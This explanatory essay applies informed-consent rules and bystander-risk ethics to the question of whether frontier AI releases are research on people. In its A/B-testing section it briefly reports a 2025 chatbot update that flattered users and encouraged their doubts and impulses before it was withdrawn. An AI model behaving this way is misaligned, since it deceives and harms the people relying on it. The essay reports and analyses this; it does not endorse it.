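# Research without informed consent, and whether frontier AI deployment could qualify

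## What is informed consent for, and how can research go ahead without it?

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research, given after hearing its purpose, its risks and the alternatives. Researchers who study people normally need it from each participant before they begin, and an independent committee must also approve the study. But regulators in many countries let researchers ask later, or not at all, when a study carries very little risk, when it compares whole hospitals or villages, or when patients are unconscious and treatment cannot wait. Each exception has its own conditions.

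Since at least 2022, critics of artificial intelligence have used the language of research ethics to object that developers who release powerful and poorly understood systems are experimenting on people who never agreed to it. Whether a release counts as an experiment is disputed. Even if it does, it might be permissible, because research without consent is sometimes allowed and a release might meet the conditions.

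### What consent protects

People ordinarily have a right not to have others interfere with their bodies, property and lives. The philosopher Tom Dougherty calls this a "perimeter of rights". *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* treats consent as a switch that turns this protection off. A patient who agrees to an operation turns it off only for that surgeon and that operation, so a cut that would otherwise be an assault becomes treatment. Agreeing to a blood test is not agreeing to a biopsy, and one patient's consent does not waive anyone else's rights.

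The usual philosophical argument for informed consent comes from Kant. According to *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?*, people have moral worth because they can reason about their own ends, so others must respect their choices and may not treat them merely as a means. On this view, a researcher who enrols someone without asking wrongs that person even if the study turns out to be harmless.

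Consent also has the more practical purpose of protecting people from harm. Someone who is told the risks can refuse those that are too dangerous for her, and she knows things about her own life (a pregnancy, a job that depends on steady hands) that a committee does not. *Money matters*, a paper on consent to the cost of medical treatment, distinguishes this "risk function" from the "permissive function" of letting a doctor touch the patient at all, and from a third function that concerns the relationship between doctor and patient. *Ethical issues in biomedical research using electronic health records* includes a list of seven functions from Neal Dickert and colleagues, among them making research transparent, promoting public trust, and letting people join only the projects that fit their values. For example, a person may think a study is safe and still refuse because she dislikes what the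 results will be used for.

A substitute for consent can serve some of these purposes without serving others, and much of the argument over exceptions is about which ones. A competent committee may protect a patient from harm as well as she could herself, perhaps better, and publicity can help somewhat with trust, but neither lets her make the decision. According to the review of health-records research, US and European law already allow a complete waiver of consent for such studies, but a waiver "disables individual control over data" and can undermine trust in researchers and hospitals.

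### Nuremberg, Helsinki and Belmont

Three documents made consent central to research ethics. The first is now known as *The Nuremberg Code* (1947). American judges at Nuremberg set out its ten principles for permissible experiments in their judgment at the criminal trial of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The judges accepted that some human experiments, within reasonable bounds, conform to medical ethics, and they acknowledged the defenders' argument that such experiments yield results for the good of society that no other method can supply. They made consent the first principle and called it "absolutely essential".

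The first principle requires that the person have the legal capacity to consent and be free of force, fraud, deceit, duress and "over-reaching". She must also understand enough to make an enlightened decision, so the experimenter has to tell her the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and methods. Benefit to society does not excuse an experimenter from any of this. Read literally, the principle also rules out research on infants and unconscious patients, since they have no legal capacity to consent. Every modern exception therefore departs from the letter of the Code, and its defenders have to argue that the judges, who had prisoners in mind, did not consider cases such as patients in cardiac arrest.

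The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 as guidance written by doctors for doctors. According to the WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the first major revision, in Tokyo in 1975, emphasised informed consent. A workgroup led by the American physician Jack Resneck Jr. prepared the latest revision, from 2024, through regional meetings, including one on research during public health emergencies and another on including communities. Unlike the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration allows research on people who cannot consent if researchers get consent from a legally authorised representative. In narrow circumstances, when no representative is available and the research cannot wait, researchers can rely on an ethics committee's prior approval.

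The third document is American. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed the course of untreated syphilis in poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available, so as not to interrupt the study. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that created a national commission of eleven members, among them physicians, lawyers, ethicists and the president of the National Council of Negro Women. After nearly four years of monthly meetings the commission produced the Belmont Report (1979), which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes as its statement of principles. There are three:

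- Respect for persons: treat people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protect those who are less able to.
- Beneficence: do no harm, and make possible benefits as large and possible harms as small as one can.
- Justice: share out the burdens and the benefits of research fairly.

The commissioners derived a practical duty from each principle. Respect for persons leads to informed consent, beneficence to an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice to fair selection of participants. They divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, so a signature on a form that the signer did not understand would not count. They suggested that investigators disclose enough for a "reasonable volunteer" to decide whether to help, knowing that the procedure is not necessary for her care and perhaps not fully understood by anyone. The investigator's duty to check that people have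 understood grows with the seriousness of the risk.

Psychologists sometimes cannot tell participants what a study is about without spoiling it. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information only if doing so is truly necessary to the research, no undisclosed risk is more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to tell participants afterwards where appropriate. Researchers may never hide a risk to win someone's cooperation.

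The Belmont Report allows an argument from great benefits to humanity, but that argument does not settle the matter alone. The report cites the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that one should not injure one person whatever the gain to others. It adds that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and that learning this may expose people to harm. As a compromise, it gives special weight to the risks and benefits to the participant, while allowing that other people's interests may sometimes be enough to justify the risk, provided that the participants' rights are protected.

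### Review boards and the routes around prior consent

Human research needs approval from a review board, an independent committee called an institutional review board in the United States and a research ethics committee in most other countries. Before a study starts, the board's members read its plan and may approve it, demand changes or refuse. In the United States, most of the board's legal powers come from the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human-subjects research.

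The Belmont Report describes how a review board should assess risk. The board first asks whether the study's assumptions are sound. It then separates the kind of harm from its probability and size, which phrases like "small risk" often blur, and checks the investigator's estimates against known facts and other studies. It also asks whether the study needs human subjects at all. If the study could seriously impair someone, the board should be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification, usually a likely benefit to that person.

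Consent does not make this review unnecessary. Some treatment of human beings is never justifiable, in the commissioners' view, however willing the volunteer. An ordinary study thus has to satisfy both the participant and the board, and a study without prior consent leans much harder on the board. Five routes lead to such a study:

- Under a minimal-risk waiver, a review board's judgement replaces the participant's, on the finding (among others) that the study carries no more risk than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
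- In a cluster trial, which randomises groups such as hospitals or villages instead of individuals, researchers who do not ask each person rely on a board's waiver and on the permission of a gatekeeper, someone with authority to let them into the group or to protect its interests.
- The US emergency exception, which covers some trials in patients who cannot consent, substitutes discussion with the affected communities before the trial begins, together with public notice and independent monitoring.
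- Deferred consent replaces permission beforehand with a request afterwards, when staff ask the patient or a relative to agree to continued participation or to the use of the data.
- An opt-out arrangement takes the absence of a refusal for agreement.

In practice, researchers combine these approaches. A cluster trial may run under a waiver and also offer an opt-out, and researchers running emergency trials commonly ask survivors whether they are willing to stay in the study.

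### Frontier AI and the charge of an experiment on everyone

Frontier AI deployment means making the most capable general-purpose AI systems available for use, inside or outside the company that built them. OpenAI's ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, gives an idea of the scale. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 400 million in February 2025, according to a table of OpenAI's disclosures compiled by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). It passed one billion in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September, the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. That is roughly one person in seven worldwide. More than 100 million customers pay for it. These counts come from OpenAI and are only a rough guide to frontier use, because they include people on weaker versions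 and leave out everyone who uses only a competitor's system.

The other six in seven may still encounter these systems. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) describes Dots, an OpenAI agent that works on its own virtual computer, connects to more than 10,000 services, and will soon have its own email addresses and take part in meetings. People who receive its emails will be dealing with the system because someone else chose to use it. Sometimes people aren't told that they are dealing with AI. In 2025, researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich secretly placed AI bots in a Reddit debating forum to see whether they could change people's minds. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots posted more than a thousand comments, some while posing as a sexual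 assault survivor or a trauma counsellor. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, thought the method was flawed and the ethical breach was the bigger problem. Some experts also believe, and others doubt, that advanced AI carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of death or severe harm on a global scale. If it does, avoiding chatbots would not protect anyone from that risk.

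The Reddit study was clearly research, but critics have applied the same standard to releases that were not part of any university study. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber who works on machine learning, trained a chatbot on posts from the message board 4chan and let it post there. Nine more bots made 15,000 posts in a day. Fortune (2022) reported that Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused him of human experiments "without consent or oversight".

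Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the same charge against the whole industry. In the 2023 magazine article *Despite Doomsday Warnings*, he described the spread of chatbots as "an experiment on 8 billion people" and said he did not think any of them had consented. He worries mainly about future systems. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, that controlling a superintelligent system is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), he proposed building narrow systems, each highly capable in one field, instead of general superintelligence.

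Over a billion people choose to use ChatGPT, so the claim that "none of us consented" needs qualifying. Yampolskiy argues in *Despite Doomsday Warnings* that nobody can meaningfully explain a model with a trillion parameters, which would suggest that users do not know what they are agreeing to. But research ethics seems to require less understanding than this. Belmont's reasonable volunteer can agree to a procedure that no one fully understands, as long as she is told so and told the range of risk. A user could in principle do the same. Whether OpenAI's customers have received such a warning is a separate question, and their agreement would not cover people who never signed up.

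Others reject the word "experiment", for different reasons. Some point out that a company selling a product is not testing a hypothesis, and the Belmont commissioners held that a procedure is not research merely because it is new or untested. Some think the danger is far smaller than Yampolskiy does, or expect developers to solve the safety problems as they arise, with AI's help. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that he hears this often and does not consider it a real counterargument. Some accept that the danger may be serious but see no reason to handle it with rules written for clinics and laboratories, since societies have governed cars, electricity and the internet through legislation and liability without first getting each person's consent.

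## Is releasing a frontier AI system research?

People who call an AI release an experiment often mean only that nobody knows how it will turn out. That is also true of elections and new motorways, but review boards have no authority over those because they aren't research. A company that is simply selling a product doesn't need a waiver of consent, because the research rules don't require it to ask for consent.

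### Research and practice

Congress told the Belmont commissioners to consider where research ends and ordinary medicine begins, and their report opens with this distinction. It uses "practice" to mean, for the most part, help designed solely to benefit a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and draw conclusions, and so to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", such as a theory or a statement of how two things are related. A doctor who gives a patient an antibiotic for pneumonia is practising medicine. If she follows a written protocol and gives half her pneumonia patients one antibiotic and half another to find out which works better, she is doing research, even though every patient gets treatment.

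The Belmont Report does not count a surgeon's improvised operation as research merely because it is new. But it says that radically new procedures should be formally studied at an early stage to establish whether they are safe and effective, and that medical practice committees should insist on this for major innovations. It also says that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed.

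*The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) traces the distinction to Senate hearings in 1973. Senator Edward Kennedy asked whether the country could tolerate a system in which the individual physician alone determines the safety of an experimental procedure. Critics of AI companies now raise a similar concern about developers. Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught law at Yale, told Kennedy that doctors were increasingly labelling studies as therapy because therapy fell outside the existing guidelines. Robert Levine, who worked for the commission, wrote in 1975 that nobody could describe research and practice as mutually exclusive, but the commissioners decided in early 1976 that the two could be described that way. In their view, research and practice may occur together but do not lie on a continuum.

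The commissioners invented the concept of "generalizable knowledge" to distinguish what researchers learn from a trial from what a doctor learns by diagnosing one patient. According to Beauchamp and Saghai, nobody had carefully analysed the concept in the regulations or the bioethics literature by 2012, although the whole system of review depends on it.

The commissioners left practice alone largely for political reasons, not because they had concluded it was safe. Robert Cooke, a commissioner, said that a mandate covering all of medicine would have raised such a fuss in Congress and among doctors that the commission would never have existed. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff, suspected that Congress had wrongly assumed research to be inherently more dangerous than normal practice. So Belmont gives little support to the argument that an activity needs no comparable oversight because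 it is not research.

Selling access to a chatbot does not fit the definition of practice very well, since the company is also trying to make money, but that doesn't make it research. The commissioners considered a similar case, blood donation, which also fits the definition poorly because it benefits someone other than the donor. They reasoned that it was not research because it is not meant to produce generalizable knowledge. By the same reasoning, whether a release is research depends on what the developer is trying to learn from it.

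### What US law covers

The Common Rule follows Belmont closely. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as a systematic investigation, including development, testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator does one of two things:

- obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses or analyses them; or
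- obtains, uses, analyses or generates private information, or samples, that can identify the person.

"Intervention" includes changing someone's surroundings for research purposes, and "interaction" includes communication. If a developer stores a chatbot user's conversations under her name and studies them, she could fit this definition. The definition could not cover people who have never used the system and about whom the developer knows nothing, even if the system affects them.

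However, the Common Rule applies only to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't cover a company spending its own money. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules, which define research differently. Marshall University's guidance for its researchers gives the FDA definition as an experiment that involves a "test article" and one or more human subjects. A test article is, roughly, a drug, device or other product that the agency regulates. An app that claims to diagnose depression might be one, but a general chatbot that helps people write emails is not. Most of what AI companies do with their users therefore falls outside both sets of rules, because it involves no federal funding and no regulated medical product.

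After the release of GPT-4, a behavioural scientist at an American university called it indefensible that an academic must ask a review board before studying the behaviour of ten people, while OpenAI was gathering detailed personal data from over 100 million users without asking one. The critic argued that OpenAI was plainly seeking generalizable knowledge, because the data would become new model parameters and insights into machine learning and how people use machines. The critic added that a candid consent form would have had to warn users that their data might help build systems that could take their jobs or endanger humanity.

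The critic also suggested that OpenAI might be breaking the Common Rule if it had ever received federal research money. That seems legally wrong, because the rule applies to the research that an agency supports, so an old grant for one project would not bring the company's other work under it. The complaint about unequal treatment is much stronger. Two investigators could do the same thing to the same people, and only the one with a federal grant would need a board's approval.

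### Whether the line falls in the right place

In 2013 a group of bioethicists, including Beauchamp, argued that regulators should stop using the distinction between research and treatment to decide what needs oversight. They were writing about medicine, particularly hospitals that study their own patients' records to improve care.

Their argument was partly conceptual. Systematic data collection cannot distinguish research from treatment, because American hospitals must collect data systematically to keep their accreditation. Generalizability comes in degrees, since a finding may hold for one surgeon's patients, for one hospital, or for everyone with a disease. In some fields, research and treatment have merged. Nearly all American children with cancer are treated under a research protocol, and doctors regard enrolment as the standard of care.

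The rest of the argument was about risk. Several reviews had found that patients in trials do no worse than patients outside them, and many ordinary treatments have never been properly tested. The group's most striking example was high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for breast cancer. About 40,000 women received it outside the trial on weak evidence, while about 1,000 joined the trial, which found that the treatment caused considerable harm and worked no better than standard care. The women outside the trial took a similar risk with less protection, and their treatment produced little evidence about whether it worked. These bioethicists wanted oversight to match the risk and burden to the patient, whether the activity is called research or treatment.

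Brody and Miller (2013), in *The Research-Clinical Practice Distinction, Learning Health Systems, and Relationships*, supported making such learning easier but thought that giving up the distinction between research and practice was the wrong way to do it. Some of the arguments for giving it up reminded them of conceptual errors from before the Belmont Report. They also thought the critics had overlooked the patient's relationship with the doctor or investigator. A patient ordinarily expects her doctor to choose what is best for her, while an investigator also has a research aim that she ought to know about.

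It is hard to say how far this point carries over to AI. Few people believe that a software company acts solely for their good, so there is less of that trust to betray. But people do confide in chatbots about their health and their marriages, and some may assume that the exchange is meant only to help them. The reformers' approach looks more useful for the larger dangers, because a system that could cause a catastrophe could do so whether or not anyone was collecting data.

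### A government committee on AI as research

In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the US health secretary's advisory committee on protecting research participants (SACHRP) considered the argument that collecting data merely to train or check an algorithm is not research, because it is not designed to produce generalizable knowledge. The committee accepted this argument where the developer will apply the algorithm only to the original dataset. But it considered building a tool for a broader community, or for data not yet collected, "directly akin to the development of a diagnostic tool".

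A company developing a blood test for diabetes needs blood from some people so that the test will work on others. Regulators treat the people who give the blood as research participants. A company training an AI system likewise learns from some people's words or records to serve many others. The committee concluded that such a company's work should get as much regulatory oversight as the development of an in vitro diagnostic, a test done on samples outside the body.

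A frontier developer intends its systems for a broader community, which supports treating some of its work as research. But the committee was discussing the people whose data are used to build a tool, whereas release concerns the people who use it. A company that sells a finished diabetes test is not doing research on its customers. The analogy applies to release mainly to the extent that developers continue development after release. If a company trains its next model on conversations with the current one, its customers are also supplying data for development, like people who give blood to help develop a diabetes test.

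Adopting SACHRP's position would also change less than one might expect. Its recommendations are not binding, and the committee thought existing exemptions covered much AI research, especially work on public data or on records collected for another purpose. Where no exemption applied, it thought a board would probably call the research minimal risk and waive consent. But it also wrote that much AI research was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants. The committee was writing a month before the launch of ChatGPT, about things like medical records and photographs of faces, so its prediction of easy waivers should not be taken as a judgement on systems that might kill people.

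### Learning by releasing

OpenAI has said that it releases systems partly to learn. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company said it once treated the arrival of human-level AI as a single sudden event, and held back GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore follows a policy of "iterative deployment", releasing systems in steps. The stated purposes are to understand safety and misuse better, give society time to adapt, and get the benefits to people.

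OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) again endorses iterative deployment. It reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored access to a limited group. It said the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

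This comes quite close to the Common Rule's definition. OpenAI observed what happened, drew conclusions that should apply to later models, and published some of them. The definition does not require knowledge to be an activity's only or main purpose. Beauchamp and Saghai similarly read the Belmont Report to mean that if an activity combines research and practice, a board must review it as research, even when its primary goal is better treatment.

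Developers also run A/B tests, showing two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results. Such a test has the structure of a randomised trial, but without the protocol and review board. OpenAI described one in its account of a 2025 ChatGPT update. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version, although some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and released the update, which turned out to flatter people and encourage their doubts and impulses. The company withdrew it within days.

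Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance at Tilburg University, makes the broadest case for calling all this experimentation. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she describes how software companies moved from discrete releases to a "continual beta", in which the product is never finished and the company observes its users in real time. She connects this with trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and with housing projects that let families live rent-free in exchange for taking part in marketing experiments. She considers generative AI an extreme case because there is no formal mechanism for considering its possible harms, and because companies are building it into so many applications that people would struggle to avoid it.

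Taylor wants regulators to update the definition of experimentation to include digital, data-driven testing, so she in effect concedes that the current definition doesn't clearly cover it. Her examples of harm are also fairly modest (students cheating, lawyers filing briefs with invented citations), though she thinks they add up to a loss of shared standards for what is real.

The obvious reply is that releasing an AI system is a sale, not research. People use ChatGPT as a service, and some of them pay for it. Businesses routinely learn from their customers. For example, carmakers study warranty claims, and restaurants notice which dishes come back uneaten. If learning from customers turned a sale into research, most businesses would need approval from a review board.

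This reply is right about the sale, but it doesn't show that nothing else in a release is research. One rough test is to ask what the company would still do if it expected to learn nothing. OpenAI would presumably go on offering ChatGPT, but it would have no reason to assign users to different versions at random, or to let a small group use a model first and study what went wrong. So offering the product looks like commerce, while the A/B tests and at least some of the staged release look like research. The test gives no clear answer when a developer says it can find certain dangers only through use. A carmaker may also learn from crashes, but it is supposed to check that the brakes work before it sells the car.

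### Facebook and Koko

Two earlier cases show how companies have defended themselves when they could hardly deny doing research. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another, to see whether emotions spread between people online. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics then at Cornell University published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote more negatively, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positively, but the effects were tiny, roughly one word in a thousand.

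Facebook had not told the users about the study. The published paper said that everyone had agreed to the company's data use policy when they opened an account, and that this amounted to informed consent. Forbes then reported that Facebook had added research to the uses listed in that policy only in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Even if the policy had mentioned research earlier, it would hardly have met the Belmont Report's standard of comprehension.

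Kramer defended the study mostly by explaining its purpose. Facebook had worried that seeing friends' good news might make people feel left out, he said, and wanted to find out whether it did. He apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused. Cornell said its academics had seen only the results, so its review board had nothing to approve. The journal's editor published an expression of concern about consent and the chance to opt out, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. The study was research by any ordinary definition, since it had a hypothesis, random assignment and a published scientific paper, but the rule did not cover it.

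Koko is closer to current AI. Its free service lets people in distress receive supportive messages from other users. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) reported that most of its more than two million users had been adolescents. In October 2022, Koko let helpers draft their replies with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and then edit, send or reject the draft. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reported that about 4,000 people took part and that the test produced 30,000 messages. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, said that users rated the messages significantly higher than those written by people alone, and that response times fell by half. Koko still stopped the test after a few days because the exchange "felt kind of sterile".

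The controversy began when Morris, describing the test on Twitter, wrote that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". Readers took him to mean that Koko had deceived its users. He replied that "people" meant himself and his team, that Koko had explained the bot to users when they joined, and that each message was labelled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He also said that the test was exempt from the informed consent requirement, and Gizmodo agreed that the test had not needed a board's approval.

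If Morris's account is right, Koko treated its users a good deal better than Facebook did. The helpers chose whether to use the bot, but it is less clear whether the recipients consented. A note attached to a message discloses a machine's help only after the message has arrived, and an explanation at sign-up counts as consent only if it gave recipients enough information and they could refuse. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that people seeking this kind of help are vulnerable, and that anyone departing from standard care should "overly disclose" what they are doing. He also complained that digital mental health companies tend not to publish their failed experiments. Morris did publish his, at least on Twitter, and that led to most of the criticism.

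### Objecting to the test and accepting the policy

Michelle Meyer, a lawyer and bioethicist, thinks reactions like these are often confused. In 2019 she and her colleagues reported 16 studies in which 5,873 participants judged decisions in medicine, business and public policy. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist, and could either print the steps on the back of their badges or hang a poster in each room. Participants mostly found either choice acceptable if he imposed it on the whole hospital without testing it. They found it less acceptable for him to assign patients at random to rooms with the poster or doctors with the printed badges to find out which saved more lives.

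Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to object to an experiment comparing two policies when they would accept either policy untested. An untested policy is also a gamble with patients' lives, and nobody learns much from it. People who object only to the comparison therefore encourage managers to act on guesses and keep quiet about the results. Her findings are open to dispute, because Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found in studies of corporate experiments that people disliked an experiment no more than the worse of its two policies.

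Her argument has some force in the Facebook case. The company was already choosing which posts people saw, using a formula that presumably affected their moods, and few users had complained that the company never studied that effect. The argument would also cover an A/B test of two chatbot tones, if the company could properly have given either one to everybody.

It assumes that each option is acceptable by itself, so it does not extend to the release of a system that might be catastrophic. Roman Yampolskiy and others who fear catastrophe reject the release, and they would reject it just as firmly if the company collected no data. They would probably be more alarmed, since a developer that had stopped looking would be less likely to notice a danger in time. Their objection may therefore depend less on the release being an "experiment" than it appears to. They object to someone imposing a grave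 risk on people who have not agreed to it, which a product can do as well as a study.

### Why the answer matters for waivers

If releasing a frontier system is not research, the developer has no duty under research ethics to obtain consent, but it also cannot defend the release by citing trials that review boards have allowed without consent. A waiver of consent covers one particular study and gives no general authority to impose risks on strangers. The developer would need another justification, perhaps the kind that societies accept for cars and electricity.

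If releasing a frontier AI system is instead research, in whole or in part, a developer could in principle conduct it without informed consent, but only by meeting the conditions of whichever exception it relies on. The developer cannot claim the latitude researchers have without accepting the review that comes with it.

Regulators sometimes permit experiments on people who have not consented. Critics who insist that releasing a frontier AI system is such an experiment therefore also have to say which of the conditions for permission it fails.

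## What do research rules owe people who never use the system?

Consent rules protect the people whom researchers study. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would not be participants in any research, and the Common Rule's definition of a human subject would not cover them.

Research ethicists call people bystanders when research puts them at risk without making them participants. Medical research has many bystanders. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the report of a workshop run by the US Office for Human Research Protections, describes a university project to supply recycled waste water to the showers and toilets in some dormitory rooms. The students living there would give consent and be told not to brush their teeth with the water, but their visitors would not be warned.

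Research can gravely harm bystanders. The Tuskegee researchers studied only men, but the US government later compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result of the study, according to SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022).

### What a board may count

Before approving a study under the Common Rule, a board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. But the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy, among those risks (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)).

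Research rules count benefits to society in a study's favour, since knowledge is important largely because it helps other people, but they mostly do not count harms to society against it. SACHRP, the health secretary's advisory committee, complained about this imbalance in its October 2022 advice on AI. It found the same problem in the rules for consent forms, which must describe the foreseeable risks to the subject but the benefits "to the subject or to others". The committee pointed out that both harms and benefits may reach everyone, but the regulations allow only the benefits to be considered.

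Suppose researchers use hospital records to build a program that decides which patients should see a specialist. A review board can count the program's help to patients as a benefit of the study. If the program also learns from the records to pass over poor patients, the committee thought most boards would not count that harm, because they would read the rules' exclusion as covering harms to groups. It concluded that AI research benefits from this discrepancy because its most important harms fall on groups.

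There is still a reasonable case for the exclusion. A review board, which may have as few as five members, is badly placed to predict how a finding will change society, and if it were free to speculate it could block research whose conclusions it disliked. Seven months before its complaint, SACHRP had called the exclusion a "useful boundary". In its example, a board reviewing a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders should consider whether the study will stigmatise the families, but not whether politicians might one day use the results to send such boys to boot camps.

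The committee's two positions are compatible because in March it was trying to limit what boards have to do, and in October it recommended that the health department weigh harms to groups when deciding which AI research to fund.

For AI, much depends on what counts as "applying knowledge". If a developer gives a new agent to a thousand testers and it breaks into a hospital's computers during the test, the research itself has harmed the hospital's patients, and the exclusion gives a board no reason to ignore them. Suppose the developer then uses what it learned to build a much more capable agent two years later, and that agent causes a disaster. The disaster looks like a long-range effect of applying the knowledge, so under the exclusion, a board reviewing the original test should not have considered it. People who fear a catastrophe mostly worry about systems more capable than today's. Even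 if every AI developer had to go before a review board, the board would have to disregard much of what these people fear.

The rules also give bystanders little protection from direct harm. The approval criteria mention only risks to subjects. Boards must have procedures for reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others", and special rules protect fetuses. But as *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* points out, US standards set no specific limit on the risk to other bystanders and do not require their consent. SACHRP noted that the regulations do not forbid boards from considering bystanders and that many boards already do. It recommended that all boards do so when the risk to bystanders is more than minimal.

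The committee suggested judging these risks by how likely and how large they are, whether anyone could foresee them, and their "causal proximity", meaning how directly the harm follows from the research. For example, the harm is direct if a volunteer in an infection study infects a relative at home, but indirect if the relative then has a rare reaction to an unusual treatment for that infection. The committee suggested that boards disregard indirect harms, even serious and common ones.

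This seems a poor rule for catastrophes, which often come at the end of a chain of events. The committee's survey of foreign guidance contains a counterexample. Australian ethics committees that review transplants of animal organs into people must consider the "potential for catastrophic harm" to non-participants, because an animal disease might cross to the patient and then spread. Such an epidemic would need many steps after the operation, but the Australians count it anyway, presumably because it would be so bad.

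### Zika volunteers and the partners of HIV patients

Much of the recent work on bystanders began with Zika, a virus that can cause severe birth defects. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a panel of outside experts whether it should fund a human challenge trial for Zika, in which researchers would deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study the disease or test a vaccine. The panel thought the volunteers could accept the risk, with proper consent and a period of confinement. But nobody knew how long volunteers would remain infectious after going home, and they might infect an unborn child or a sexual partner who had never heard of the trial.

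Panel members argued in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, Science, 2018) that existing regulation and oversight dealt poorly with risks to bystanders and with research whose value to society depends heavily on circumstances. The proposed Zika challenge trial raised both problems. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist who had served on the panel, recalled at the OHRP workshop that it wanted the risk to bystanders to be "near zero", as in earlier challenge trials, and that this was impossible while so little was known about transmission. The trial's value was also doubtful, because vaccine developers did not plan to wait for its results. According to The Hastings Center, the panel advised NIH not to go ahead at that time, though it thought a Zika challenge trial might be justifiable in principle.

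HIV cure trials are a clearer case of risk to people outside a study, because participants' partners have been infected. A daily pill now keeps most patients healthy and stops them from passing on the virus. No blood test can show that someone is cured, so the only way to find out whether an experimental cure works is to stop the pills and see whether the virus returns. If it does, the patient may infect someone before the researchers notice.

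Donn Colby, a physician who works on such trials, told the workshop about two participants who had infected their regular partners, even though the researchers had counselled those partners. Such cases are rare, as far as anyone knows. Researchers try to prevent them by turning away volunteers who take sexual risks, testing participants often, and offering partners counselling and preventive drugs. They can do less for casual partners because they may never hear about them.

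Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers who has written about the risk to these partners, asked whether researchers could protect them too much. If doctors restart the pills at the first trace of virus, they may never learn whether the cure would have controlled it. Colby did not think the trials had reached that point, and said the trials now accept somewhat more risk than they once did. Seema Shah, the first author of the Zika paper, answered that scientific value matters but does not justify unlimited risk to third parties. Eyal has also objected that bystanders get too little attention. In 2019 he and three colleagues criticized a leading set of international guidelines for acknowledging some risks to bystanders but recommending only "sensitivity" to them.

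### Whether bystanders have a weaker claim

Walen (2020), in *Using, Risking, and Consent*, argues that bystanders have a weaker claim to be asked than participants do, even though bystanders have not volunteered for anything. Researchers use participants as a means to their results, so they normally need consent before exposing them to substantial risk. They do not use bystanders this way. In a challenge trial, researchers get their data from the infected volunteer's body. They gain nothing if he infects his wife, and would prefer that she stay well. Walen considers the risk to her easier to justify without consent because it is only a side effect of the research.

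Shah took the opposite view at the OHRP workshop. She saw no good moral distinction between a bystander and a participant who has not consented, and thought harm to a bystander might be more troubling. Someone who doesn't know about a risk can't take precautions against it. This matters most when the risk is unfamiliar. A person who has never been near a Zika outbreak has no reason to suspect that her boyfriend might give her the virus.

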